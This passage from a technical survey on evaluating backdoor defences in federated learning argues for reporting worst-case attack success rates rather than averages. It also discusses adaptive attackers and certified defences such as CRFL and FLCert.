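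Abacha and colleagues report where their defence fails. Under the centralised attack, FedSurrogate's ASR stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, but rose to 15.32% at 40% and 74.94% at 45%. Accuracy stayed at 84 to 85% as ASR rose. At 45%, nine of the 20 clients are malicious and 11 are honest. The trusted cluster needs at least 11 members, so an entirely honest cluster has to include every honest client, and one unusual honest client is enough to prevent that.

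### What the original papers report

Xu and colleagues got very different results when they tested AlignIns under conditions that look almost the same, with 20 clients, 20% malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The table gives ASR in per cent on non-IID CIFAR-10.

| | Centralised | Distributed | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 30% poisoned: FedAvg | 42.34 | 42.24 | 42.29 |
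| Xu and colleagues, 30% poisoned: AlignIns | 2.48 | 1.54 | 2.73 |
| Xu and colleagues, 50% poisoned: FedAvg | 86.33 | 71.64 | 76.63 |
| Xu and colleagues, 50% poisoned: AlignIns | 1.70 | 1.10 | 2.08 |
| Abacha and colleagues, 30% poisoned: FedAvg | 99.77 | 46.42 | 99.53 |
| Abacha and colleagues, 30% poisoned: AlignIns | 87.76 | 1.03 | 93.23 |

With 30% of the data poisoned, the attacks in the original paper were fairly weak, with an attack success rate of only about 42% without a defence. That cannot be the whole explanation, because AlignIns also resisted the much stronger attacks with 50% of the data poisoned. The experiments also differ in that Xu and colleagues used a nine-layer network, a plus-shaped trigger and 150 rounds, and they mention no extra training passes for malicious clients.

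AlignIns is also sensitive to its settings. It excludes clients whose direction scores lie too far from the median, with limits set in standard deviations. When Xu and colleagues relaxed both limits from one standard deviation to two, ASR under the centralised attack rose from 1.70% to 57.47%. But tightening one limit from 1 to 0.5 also raised ASR, from 2.31% to 63.60%, under an attack that keeps malicious models close to the shared one. Limits that work with one network and trigger could therefore easily fail with another. In Abacha and colleagues' own tests on IID data, AlignIns kept ASR below 0.3% against all three attacks, so their implementation works under at least some conditions.

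The two papers also report conflicting results for FoolsGold on IID data. Under the centralised attack with 30% poisoning, Xu and colleagues measured an ASR of 69.14%, while Abacha and colleagues measured 0.28%. A description such as "CIFAR-10, 20 clients, 20% malicious" therefore leaves out conditions that determine the result.

FedGrad protected against both centralised and distributed triggers in the original paper and in the later evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues reported ASRs of 2.24% for an ordinary trigger attack and 5.78% for the distributed attack on CIFAR-10. The two sets of results differ on false positives and lost accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues measured an FPR of 30% in a test with rare natural inputs, compared with 54% and 72% in the two later tests that FedGrad passed. Under the ordinary trigger attack, FedGrad lost about one point of accuracy in the original paper and nine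 in the later evaluation. There was less accuracy to lose in the original experiment, where FedAvg reached only 76.40%, compared with 90.25% in the later one.

Nguyen and colleagues tested six attack strategies, three with rare natural inputs and three with added triggers. They did not test Neurotoxin, which had appeared about a year earlier. The highest ASR they report for FedGrad in their main results is 8.02%, which gave readers no reason to expect an ASR of 99.93%.

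## How averages across attacks hide a failure, and what to report instead

Papers often summarise a defence's results against several attacks as one mean ASR, and this mean can be low even when one of the attacks succeeds. If $n$ attacks have a mean ASR of $\bar t$, their ASRs add up to $n\bar t$. A single attack can account for the whole sum, so the highest ASR can be as large as

$$\min(100\%,\; n\,\bar t)$$

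If the mean attack success rate (ASR) is limited to 5%, a single attack can reach an ASR of 15% in a test of three attacks and 100% in a test of twenty, provided the others all have an ASR of 0%.

Even on a clean model, attacks rarely have an ASR of exactly zero. If $n$ attacks have a mean ASR of $\bar t$ and all but the highest score $b$, the highest ASR is $n\bar t - (n-1)b$. For $b = 1.5\%$ and a mean of 5%, that is 12% with three attacks and 71.5% with twenty.

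Adding weak attacks lowers the mean even though the defence hasn't changed. Suppose a defence has ASRs of 30%, 1% and 1%, which average 10.7%. If the evaluator adds five attacks that barely work against any defence and score 1% here, the mean drops to 4.6% and the defence meets the limit. This can easily happen by accident, because a suite of well-known attacks may contain several that nearly every defence passes. Several popular attacks performed poorly in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which covers models trained in one place rather than by many clients, found that most defences did well against BadNets, the basic fixed-trigger attack. Near-duplicates also distort the mean. If a suite has four variants of the fixed trigger and one attack with rare natural inputs, the fixed trigger gets 80% of the weight.

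### Defences that pass on average

Abacha and colleagues ran their comparison of eight defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100 as well as CIFAR-10. These are their ASRs on MNIST, in per cent:

| | Centralised | Distributed | Neurotoxin | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.97 | 99.20 | 99.90 | 99.69 |
| Snowball | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| FedSurrogate | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| FLAME | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
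| FoolsGold | 0.16 | 7.12 | 0.62 | 2.63 |
| FedGrad | 0.34 | 0.38 | 99.84 | 33.52 |
| AlignIns | 99.93 | 5.12 | 0.07 | 35.04 |
| FLShield | 99.92 | 99.04 | 99.92 | 99.63 |
| SPMC | 99.97 | 99.24 | 99.93 | 99.71 |

Only three of the eight defences mitigate all three attacks on this dataset, and four of the others let at least one attack succeed almost every time. The paper states that most of the defences mitigate all three, with an average ASR well below 1%.

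FoolsGold's mean ASR is below a 5% limit, but its ASR against the distributed attack is above it. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where its mean was 3.60% and its ASR against the distributed attack was 10.35%. By the even-error formula, a clean model with FoolsGold's accuracy on that dataset would have an ASR of only about 0.3%. This failure is unlikely to be due to chance, because FoolsGold also exceeded 5% against the distributed attack on CIFAR-10 and on IID CIFAR-100.

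FedGrad and AlignIns have nearly the same mean on MNIST, but FedGrad fails against Neurotoxin, a specialised attack, while AlignIns fails against the simplest of the three attacks. FedGrad is the much better choice if an operator expects unsophisticated attackers, but the operator couldn't tell that from the means.

When a defense is tested against three attacks, a mean attack success rate close to a third is a warning sign. FedGrad's mean was between 33% and 34% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on each dataset it stopped two attacks but failed completely against Neurotoxin. However, three attacks that each succeed a third of the time would also produce that mean.

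Averaging can hide a loss of accuracy in the same way. On CIFAR-100, AlignIns kept ASR at or below 0.20% against every attack, and its average MTA was 4.3 points below FedAvg's. That average loss meets a five-point limit, but the loss under Neurotoxin was 6.6 points. FoolsGold meets both limits on average, with a loss of 3.3 points and an ASR of 3.60%, but on individual attacks it meets both only under Neurotoxin. It loses too much accuracy under the centralised attack, and its ASR is too high under the distributed attack.

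### A benchmark with only averages

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and with IID and non-IID data, which makes 2,040 settings. The training algorithms are FedSGD and FedOpt, and clients train for longer before sending an update under FedOpt. Seven of the attacks poison data, six by planting backdoors and one by flipping labels. For each defence, the benchmark gives the mean attack success rate (ASR) over all seven.

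| Mean ASR over seven attacks (%) | FedSGD, IID | FedSGD, non-IID | FedOpt, IID | FedOpt, non-IID | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, CIFAR-10 | 72.2 | 62.0 | 41.6 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Multi-Krum, CIFAR-10 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| FLAME, CIFAR-10 | 12.3 | 17.7 | 21.4 | 20.3 | 17.9 |
| Plain averaging, MNIST | 77.7 | 62.5 | 90.9 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| Multi-Krum, MNIST | 11.8 | 44.4 | 19.0 | 54.6 | 32.5 |
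| FLAME, MNIST | 11.8 | 30.3 | 6.3 | 40.3 | 22.2 |

Multi-Krum has the lowest mean attack success rate of any defence on CIFAR-10, but the published results don't show which attack did best against it. They give each defence's mean over the attacks and each attack's mean over the defences, and these means don't determine the individual results. If two defences and two attacks all have means of 50%, each attack may succeed half the time against each defence, or each defence may stop a different attack completely and fail completely against the other.

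The means do limit how high the ASR of any single attack could be. In Multi-Krum's worst setting on CIFAR-10, the seven ASRs add up to about 64%, so no single attack exceeded that. The true maximum may be far lower. If Zhang and colleagues included images that already belong to the target class, a clean model would have an ASR of about 10% on images with an added trigger. A mean of 8.6% could then come from six attacks at 10% and one at zero, which would mean that no backdoor worked, or from one attack at 60% and six at zero. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so another researcher could rerun the experiments to find each attack's ASR.

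A high mean also sets a lower limit on the number of failures. The mean is highest, for a given number of failures, when every failed attack reaches 100% and every other attack sits exactly at the limit $\tau$. If $k$ attacks exceed $\tau$, then

$$k \;\geq\; \frac{n(\bar t - \tau)}{1 - \tau}$$

On MNIST with FedOpt and non-IID data, Multi-Krum's mean across the seven attacks was 54.6%, so at least four of them exceeded 5%. The average over all four settings, 32.5%, combines this result with a mean of 11.8% in the easiest setting. Multi-Krum's weakness on this dataset seems to depend on non-IID data, but a reader who looked only at the last column would miss this.

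The suite also contains weak attacks. Averaged over defences and settings on CIFAR-10, BadNets had an ASR of 74.2%, but label flipping had only 9.1% and AlterMin 5.1%. AlterMin alternates between training the backdoor and making the update look normal. The average over all seven attacks is 39.3%, and without those two it is 52.2%. Zhang and colleagues recommend including Krum and Multi-Krum where data poisoning is involved. The CIFAR-10 means support this, but the recommendation would be more convincing if they reported each rule's result under its worst attack next to its mean.

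### The worst case as a security measure

Researchers who study adversarial examples have already dealt with this problem. An adversarial example is an input that someone alters slightly at test time so that a model misclassifies it, without having poisoned the training. Models that resist one kind of alteration often fail against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined two ways to combine the results. Let $\mathcal{R}(f; S)$ be model $f$'s error rate when the attacker can choose any alteration from the set $S$, such as all small rotations. For $n$ sets,

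$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{R}(f; S_i), \qquad \mathcal{R}^{\text{max}} = \mathcal{R}\Big(f;\, \bigcup_{i} S_i\Big)$$

The second measure lets the attacker pick the most damaging alteration for each input. Tramèr and Boneh use the average to show trade-offs between robustness to different kinds of alteration, but call it "not the most appropriate from a security perspective".

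Their results show how much average and worst-case accuracy can differ. They trained one CIFAR-10 model to resist rotations and shifts, then tested it on 1,000 images against those alterations and against small changes to pixels. Its average accuracy was 41.3%, but its accuracy was zero when the attacker could choose between the two kinds of alteration. Another model, trained on the worse of the two for each image, had an average accuracy of 72.4% and a worst-case accuracy of 65.7%. A mean is a fair summary when a defence does about equally well against every attack, but readers can check that only if they have the result for each attack.

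Later work found similar gaps. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) reports average and worst-case scores separately, and found that defences had improved on average but all did worse than random guessing in the worst case. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models and found that average robustness was 11.2 percentage points higher than worst-case robustness. The choice of measure also affects what researchers build. According to *RAMP* (2024), training a model against the average of several attacks generally keeps its accuracy on ordinary inputs high, but leaves it weaker in the worst case than training against the most damaging attack.

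The worst case needs a slightly different definition for backdoors. A backdoor attacker chooses an attack before or during training, and each attack in a suite produces a different model. Choosing the best attack for each test input would mean switching between models that never exist together. The attacker can only choose the attack that works best overall, so the natural measure is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{worst}}(D) = \max_{a}\; \mathrm{ASR}(D, a)$$

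where $a$ ranges over the attack suite. (Malicious clients could also plant several backdoors in one model and choose a trigger for each input, but the evaluator would have to test that as an attack of its own.)

The worst-case ASR is only a lower limit on what a backdoor attacker can achieve, so a low value doesn't guarantee robustness. The attacker can combine attacks in the suite or use others outside it. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests with rotations and pixel changes, the best model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% when the attacker could combine the two kinds instead of choosing one.

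### Pass counts and joint limits

The number of attacks for which a defence keeps ASR below a limit is easy to read, and one extreme result cannot dominate it. A stricter count also requires acceptable accuracy under that attack. The table gives both counts for the CIFAR-100 results, using the thresholds from Abacha and colleagues, which are an ASR below 5% and an MTA within five points of FedAvg's under the same attack.

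| | Mean ASR | Worst-case ASR | Attacks below 5% ASR | Attacks within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignIns | 0.18 | 0.20 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| FedSurrogate | 0.24 | 0.31 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| FLAME | 0.29 | 0.48 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Snowball | 0.37 | 0.67 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FoolsGold | 3.60 | 10.35 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| FedGrad | 33.46 | 99.97 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SPMC | 72.63 | 96.83 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
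| FLShield | 73.10 | 95.75 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

FoolsGold and FedGrad both keep two attacks below 5% ASR, but the remaining attack succeeds about one time in ten against FoolsGold and almost always against FedGrad. Papers should therefore report the worst-case ASR along with the number of attacks stopped. The worst-case ASR is not enough by itself, because it is similar for FedGrad and SPMC even though FedGrad stops two attacks and SPMC stops none.

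Only the last column separates FedSurrogate from FLAME and Snowball, which stop every attack but lose at least 12 points of accuracy. For an operator who needs a usable model and does not know which attack to expect, the most relevant question is whether a defence satisfies

$$A(\text{FedAvg}, \text{none}) - A(D, a) \leq \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ASR}(D, a) \leq \tau \quad\text{for every } a$$

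where $A$ is accuracy, $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable ASR. Here the reference is FedAvg without an attack, so that an attack that damages FedAvg's accuracy does not make the condition easier to meet.

Any such limit makes small differences look important. On MNIST, AlignIns's ASR under the distributed attack exceeds the 5% limit by 0.12 points, which is less than the sampling error on about 9,000 test images. A report should always give the ASRs alongside the pass/fail verdict.

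### Single scores

Some papers combine both measures into one number so that readers can rank defences easily. The best known is the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) define in the same way:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta\mathrm{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta\mathrm{ACC}) + 1}{2}$$

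$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}$ and $\Delta\mathrm{ACC}$ are the drops in ASR and accuracy that the defence causes. Both papers study defences for an already backdoored model and measure the drops from that model. In federated learning, the closest equivalent is the model trained with FedAvg under the same attack. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a defence that changes nothing gets 0.5.

On CIFAR-10 under Neurotoxin, FedGrad lowered accuracy from 89.74% to 82.26% and left ASR slightly higher than under FedAvg. The first term is therefore zero, and the DER is $(0 - 0.0748 + 1)/2 = 0.46$. The same calculation for the other attacks gives:

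| FedGrad's DER | Centralised | Distributed | Neurotoxin | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.65 |

This defence fails completely against one attack in three, yet its mean of 0.70 looks respectable. Snowball's mean on CIFAR-10 is 0.71 because it stopped or nearly stopped every attack but averaged only 55% accuracy. An operator would have to deal with these two failures in completely different ways, but could not distinguish them by the score. On CIFAR-100, the means for FoolsGold, AlignIns and FedSurrogate are 0.85, 0.86 and 0.87, although they meet both limits on one, two and three attacks respectively.

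FedGrad stopped the distributed attack on CIFAR-10 but had a DER of only 0.69, because that attack's ASR was just 46.42% without a defence. Even a perfect defence would have scored only 0.73. Weak attacks therefore lower a good defence's mean DER, while making its mean ASR look better. DER also gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR. The operator of a photo-sorting app might accept that equal weighting, but a bank would probably care far more about ASR.

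Clipping at zero also discards information. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, RFA raised the distributed trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 by 24 points over plain averaging, yet DER would count this as no change.

Clipping accuracy gains to zero can also hide a faulty baseline. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports an example in BackdoorBench, where the configuration for three of the sixteen attacks never lowers the learning rate during training, so the poisoned models are less accurate than they should be. Defences that briefly retrain such a model then seem to improve its accuracy, and DER counts the gain as no loss of accuracy. When Xu, Xu and Zhu changed only the learning-rate schedule for one of these attacks and ran three such defences on nearly poison-free models, an average accuracy gain of 1.84 points became an average loss of 0.78.

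This error affects published claims. *Unlearning Weight Changes* reports a mean DER of 97.09% over eight attacks for its defence, TSBD, and an average accuracy slightly higher than with no defence, which it presents as evidence of minimal cost. When Xu, Xu and Zhu ran TSBD on a never-poisoned model, its accuracy rose there too, so some of the gain has nothing to do with removing a backdoor. (TSBD's mean ASR was 2.18%, which over eight attacks leaves room for 17.4% on one of them.)

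Zhang and colleagues use a different score, which adds the share of attack-free accuracy that remains to one minus ASR, for a maximum of 2. A fully backdoored model with normal accuracy scores 1. A collapsed ten-class model that never outputs the target label scores about 1.1, so it ranks higher even though it is unusable. If a paper must report a single score, the lowest value over all attacks is safer than the mean, but readers will still need accuracy and ASR separately to see what went wrong.

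### When an average is the better summary

Averages have the clear advantage of being more stable than the worst-case result. The highest of several noisy ASRs tends to be too high, just as the lowest tends to be too low when an evaluator picks the best of several settings. If five attacks all have a true ASR of 20% and single runs vary with a standard deviation of eight points, the highest of the five results is about 29% on average. Their mean is 20% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points.

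More runs reduce this bias. With five runs per attack, the highest of the five means would be about 24%. Rerunning the worst attack and reporting only the new runs removes the remaining bias. Variation between runs often can't explain a high worst-case ASR, and it can't plausibly explain FedGrad's 99.93%.

A mean is also the right measure if the operator knows how often each attack occurs. If attack $a$ has probability $p_a$, the expected ASR is

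$$\sum_a p_a\, \mathrm{ASR}(D, a)$$

An ordinary mean treats all attacks as equally likely, so its weights usually reflect which attacks the evaluator happened to include. The formula can still show how rare an attack must be for expected ASR to stay low. On CIFAR-10, FedGrad's expected ASR stays below 5% only if fewer than about one attacker in 24 uses Neurotoxin. An operator can judge whether that is realistic. It probably isn't if attackers can find out which defence the server uses, because they would choose the attack that beats it.

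The most serious objection to worst-case ASR is that one unrealistic attack can decide it. In the CIFAR-10 results by Dao and colleagues, Krum's worst-case ASR is 100% when IBA is included, the same as plain averaging with no defence. Without IBA, Krum's is 32.5% and plain averaging's is 96.9%. The evaluator should therefore decide before the test which attacks are realistic for the intended system, and explain why, because excluding an attack after it has beaten the defence is much harder to justify. The paper should still report the results of any excluded attack, outside the summary.

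The worst-case ASR also penalises thorough evaluation, since adding an attack can raise the maximum but never lower it. A paper that tests three attacks may report a lower figure than one that tests twenty simply because it tests fewer. Comparisons between defences should therefore use the same attacks, and a worst-case ASR should always be reported with the name of the attack that produced it.

### A model results table

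A good results table has one row per attack, a row without an attack, and the summary figures underneath. *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, recommends reporting accuracy with the defence in place and no backdoor present. The FedAvg and clean-model columns show how much the defence could improve the results under each attack.

The figures below are invented percentages for a defence tested with five runs per row. The evaluator has decided in advance to accept an MTA at most three points below FedAvg's MTA without an attack, and an ASR of at most 5%.

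| Attack | FedAvg: MTA / ASR | Defence: MTA / ASR | Highest ASR in any run | Clean-model ASR | TPR / FPR | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1 / – | 88.6 / – | – | – | – / 9 | – |
| Fixed trigger, many rounds | 89.8 / 96.2 | 88.3 / 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 98 / 9 | Yes |
| Fixed trigger, one round | 89.9 / 88.4 | 88.5 / 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 100 / 9 | Yes |
| Distributed trigger | 89.9 / 71.5 | 88.2 / 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 97 / 10 | Yes |
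| Rare natural inputs | 90.0 / 62.0 | 88.4 / 17.0 | 41.0 | 1.9 | 64 / 11 | No |
| A3FL | 89.7 / 97.8 | 87.9 / 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 95 / 12 | Yes |

| Summary | |
|---|---|
| Worst-case ASR | 17.0% (rare natural inputs) |
| Largest loss of MTA | 2.2 points (A3FL) |
| Attacks within both limits | 4 of 5 |
| Mean ASR | 4.9% |

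## Attackers who adapt, and defences with proofs

The worst-case ASR over a fixed suite of attacks is only a lower bound on the ASR of the best possible attack, as Krum's result showed when the suite included IBA. An adaptive test, in which the evaluator designs an attack against the specific defence, can raise this bound. A certified defence gives an upper bound, because it comes with a proof that no attack of a stated size can change certain predictions.

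### What an adaptive test has to state

A paper that claims to test an adaptive attacker should state what the attacker knows, what budget they have and which assumption of the defence the attack targets.

Zhang and colleagues classify attacks on federated learning by whether the attacker knows the training data, the training process, the honest clients' updates, the other malicious clients' updates and the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence by definition. Knowing the honest clients' updates is a much stronger assumption, because a client normally sees only the shared model and its own update. A defence that fails only against an attacker who knows those updates may still be good enough for some systems, so papers should report results with and without that knowledge.

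*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) divides the attacker's budget into four separate limits: how many training examples the attacker changes, and how much they change each example's features, its label and the test input. The framework is for centralised training, so a federated test also has to state how many clients are malicious, how many rounds they take part in and whether they can alter their updates directly.

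An attack that leaves a defence's assumption intact hardly tests the defence. Evaluators can check whether an attack broke the assumption by logging the quantity that the defence relies on.

| Defence | Assumption | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | The update with the closest neighbours is honest | How often the selected update is malicious |
| Clipping | A backdoor needs longer updates than the bound allows | Lengths of malicious and honest updates before clipping |
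| FoolsGold | Malicious clients resemble one another more than honest ones do | Similarity within each group |
| FLTrust | A malicious update points away from the server's | Trust scores of malicious and honest clients |

A low ASR is better evidence for the defence when the log shows that malicious updates no longer stand out, because the attacker may have had to give up the backdoor to blend in. If the updates still stand out, a low ASR means only that the attacker failed to adapt in this attack.

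Two other checks can expose a weak adaptive attack. It should do at least as well as the best attack in the fixed suite, since an adaptive attacker could always use that one instead. Its ASR should also rise as the attacker's budget grows. If ASR stays near zero even when most clients are malicious, the evaluator should suspect an error in the attack code before crediting the defence.

### How often researchers test adaptive attackers

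*The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 58% of the defences were tested against an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences, 55% at AI conferences). This count contradicts the survey's introduction, which says such testing is "almost never" done. The count doesn't measure how strong the adaptive attacks were.

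The survey also found that over 73% of defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. To see how much the dataset matters, Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences on three datasets of increasing difficulty. On MNIST, the best defence, PDB, had accuracy of about 99% and ASR below 10%. On CIFAR-100, the best was NAD, with accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s on convolutional networks and ASR of about 25%. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift worked, with accuracy of 66 to 80% and ASR of at most 1%. All the others either let the backdoor through or lost nearly all their accuracy.

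A defence that succeeded on a hard dataset could still fail on an easier one. On CIFAR-100, Metasift's average accuracy was only about 12%, and its ASR reached 68% when a fifth of the data was poisoned. The experiments used each defence's default settings, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates what several defences could do. Some failures may therefore come from settings that suit one dataset but not another, though an operator with a new dataset would face the same problem.

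All five attacks in these experiments already existed, and none was designed to defeat a particular defence. The results are therefore evidence about datasets and do not establish how the defences would perform against adaptive attackers. But they show why an adaptive test cannot replace the fixed suite. One defence let BadNets, a simple attack, reach an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100, and Abad and colleagues warn against assuming that a defence that survives hard attacks will also stop simple ones.

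The survey covers backdoor defences in general. Nearly 60% of them work on a model after training, often with clean data that a federated server does not have, so its percentages don't describe aggregation rules. Its guidelines carry over with some additions:

| Guideline | What it means for an aggregation rule |
|---|---|
| Use varied models, datasets and triggers | Vary the division of data among clients too |
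| Give every defence the same tuning effort | Include the server's learning rate and the assumed number of attackers |
| Report results without an attack | Train from scratch under FedAvg and under the defence |
| Report running time | Measure the server's time per round with the intended number of clients |
| Repeat the runs | Redraw the clients and the data division |
| Always test an adaptive attacker | Assume the attacker knows the rule, and limit their share of clients |

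The survey directly supports the guideline on repeated runs. Over ten runs of one attack on CIFAR-100, accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them.

### Why detection has limits

Even a very good detector cannot rule out every backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced edge-case attacks, proved that under technical conditions on the network and its data, a model vulnerable to adversarial examples can also be given a backdoor by changing its weights. A general defence against backdoors would therefore also have to solve adversarial examples, a long-standing open problem.

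They also showed that backdoors can be hard to detect. For networks built from ReLU units, a standard component, deciding whether a network matches a clean reference function on every possible input is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can do this for all such networks in polynomial time. When inputs are uniformly distributed, a backdoor can also occupy a region so small that gradient-based methods will almost certainly miss it.

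Random testing has the same difficulty. If a share $q$ of inputs triggers a backdoor, $n$ random tests all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. When $q$ is one in a million, 100,000 tests all miss it about 90% of the time.

These worst-case results show that some backdoors are infeasible to find, but a backdoor triggered by a patch of pixels in an ordinary image classifier may still be easy to detect, especially if the defender can guess roughly what triggers look like. A server can also still limit an attacker's influence without finding the backdoor, which is how certified defences work.

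### CRFL: a certificate for small changes

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents what it describes as the first general framework for certifying federated learning against backdoors. In each round, the server averages the updates as usual and adds the result to the model. It then clips the length of the whole model, rather than of each update, and adds random noise to every parameter. In the last round, it clips the model but adds no noise.

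To classify an input, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote. The votes give a lower bound $p_A$ on the winning label's probability and an upper bound $p_B$ on the runner-up's. If $p_A$ is well above $p_B$, a slightly different model would have chosen the same label. The proof bounds how far a backdoor of a given size can move the model, which gives a radius for each test input. If the attacker changed each poisoned training example by less than this radius, the prediction is the same as it would have been without the attack.

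For $R$ identical attackers, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{RAD} = \frac{\sigma}{R\,L\,c}\,\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\big)}{2\,\Pi}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the training noise, and $L$ bounds how strongly a change in the data can affect the gradient. One attacker's strength, $c$, is the product of its weight in the average, the factor by which it scales its update, its number of local training steps, its learning rate and its share of poisoned examples. $\Pi$ is a product over the later, attack-free rounds and is at most 1.

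In the default MNIST experiment, one of 20 clients attacks in a single round, scales its update tenfold and poisons 5% of its examples. With the published settings ($\sigma = 0.01$, $L \approx 4.1$ and $c = 0.00075$), the certified radius is about 1.3 for an input with $p_A = 0.7$ and $p_B = 0.1$. The trigger in the experiments had a length of 0.1, which is well within that radius.

The certified radius would not cover many ordinary triggers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white 3×3 patch on a black background has a length of 3. With 1,000 noisy copies, statistical uncertainty keeps $p_A$ below about 0.94 and $p_B$ above about 0.06 even if every copy agrees, so no radius in this setting can exceed about 2. A second attacker would halve the radius, and scaling the update a hundredfold instead of tenfold would cut it to a tenth. Xie and colleagues suggest treating an edge-case attack as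 a change to the whole example, but that change is far larger than a small patch.

In theory, the radius grows without limit as honest clients continue training, because each later round multiplies $\Pi$ by a factor below 1. That factor depends on the ratio of the clipping bound to the noise. In the MNIST experiment the ratio is at least 300, which makes the factor practically 1, so further rounds barely increase the radius. Reducing the ratio to 3 at a clipping bound of 3 would require $\sigma = 1$. Because the model has 7,850 parameters, the noise would then have a typical length of about 89, roughly thirty times the maximum length of the clipped model. Fang and Chen found that adding enough noise to CRFL to stop a strong attack greatly reduced its accuracy.

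The proof also relies on restrictive assumptions. It assumes that all the attackers strike once, in the same round, although Xie and colleagues outline an extension to repeated attacks. The loss must be convex, which is true of the logistic regression in their experiments but not of deep networks. Their formula for $L$ also assumes that the attacker leaves labels unchanged, whereas the attackers in the experiments relabel their poisoned examples. They note that $L$ can be adapted to include label changes, but the published radii account only for the trigger pattern.

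CRFL reports two scores at each radius. The certified rate is the share of test inputs with at least that radius, and certified accuracy counts only those that the model also classifies correctly. An inaccurate model can therefore have a high certified rate if its predictions are consistent. In one comparison in *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), with ten clients, four of them malicious, CRFL had a certified rate of 93.4% and a certified accuracy of 67.5%. A variant called Perturbing had a higher certified rate at the same radius, 99.4%, but a certified accuracy of only 56.2%.

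### FLCert: a certificate for a few clients

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) limits the number of malicious clients instead of the size of their changes. In the deterministic version, FLCert-D, the server assigns each client to one of $N$ groups by user ID. Each group trains its own model, using FedAvg or any other rule, and the $N$ models vote on each test input.

A malicious client belongs to only one group, so it can influence only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner $y$ has $n_y$ votes and the runner-up $z$ has $n_z$, the prediction is safe against up to

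$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - \mathbf{1}[z<y]}{2} \right\rfloor$$

malicious clients. The term $\mathbf{1}[z<y]$ is 1 if the runner-up has the lower class number, because ties go to the lower number, and 0 otherwise. With 300 votes for the digit 7 and 150 for the digit 1, for example, 74 malicious clients cannot change the prediction. With 75, the vote could be tied at 225 each and the digit 1 would win.

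Certified accuracy at $m$ is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and whose $m^*$ is at least $m$. It falls as $m$ rises. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups on MNIST, the published figures and the formula give the following curve, in per cent:

| Malicious clients | 1 to 99 | 100 | 101 to 250 | More than 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLCert-D, IID | At least 81 | 81 | At most 81 | 0 |
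| FLCert-D, non-IID | At least 74 | 74 | At most 74 | 0 |
| FedAvg, one model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CRFL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the formula, since a lead can't exceed 500 votes. The zeros for CRFL come from testing it against clients that can change their data without limit, which its certificate isn't meant to cover. Without malicious clients, FedAvg and CRFL are more accurate than FLCert, because each of FLCert's models is trained on data from only about two clients.

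Using more groups lets the defence tolerate more malicious clients but leaves each model with less training data. Cao and colleagues use only 20 groups for 100 clients on CIFAR-10, so FLCert-D can certify a prediction against at most ten malicious clients. This limit depends on the number of groups, not the size of the population. For their word-prediction task, with 80,000 users and 500 groups, the limit is 250, or 0.3% of users. An attacker who can register many fake accounts could exceed that.

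In the other version, FLCert-P, the server draws the groups at random and estimates how all possible groups would vote. On CIFAR-10, this version could not certify robustness to even one malicious client. To keep the chance of any wrong certificate on 10,000 test images below 0.1%, each estimate needs a very wide margin of error. Even if all 20 models agree, the lower bound on the winner's share is only about 45%, so the method abstains.

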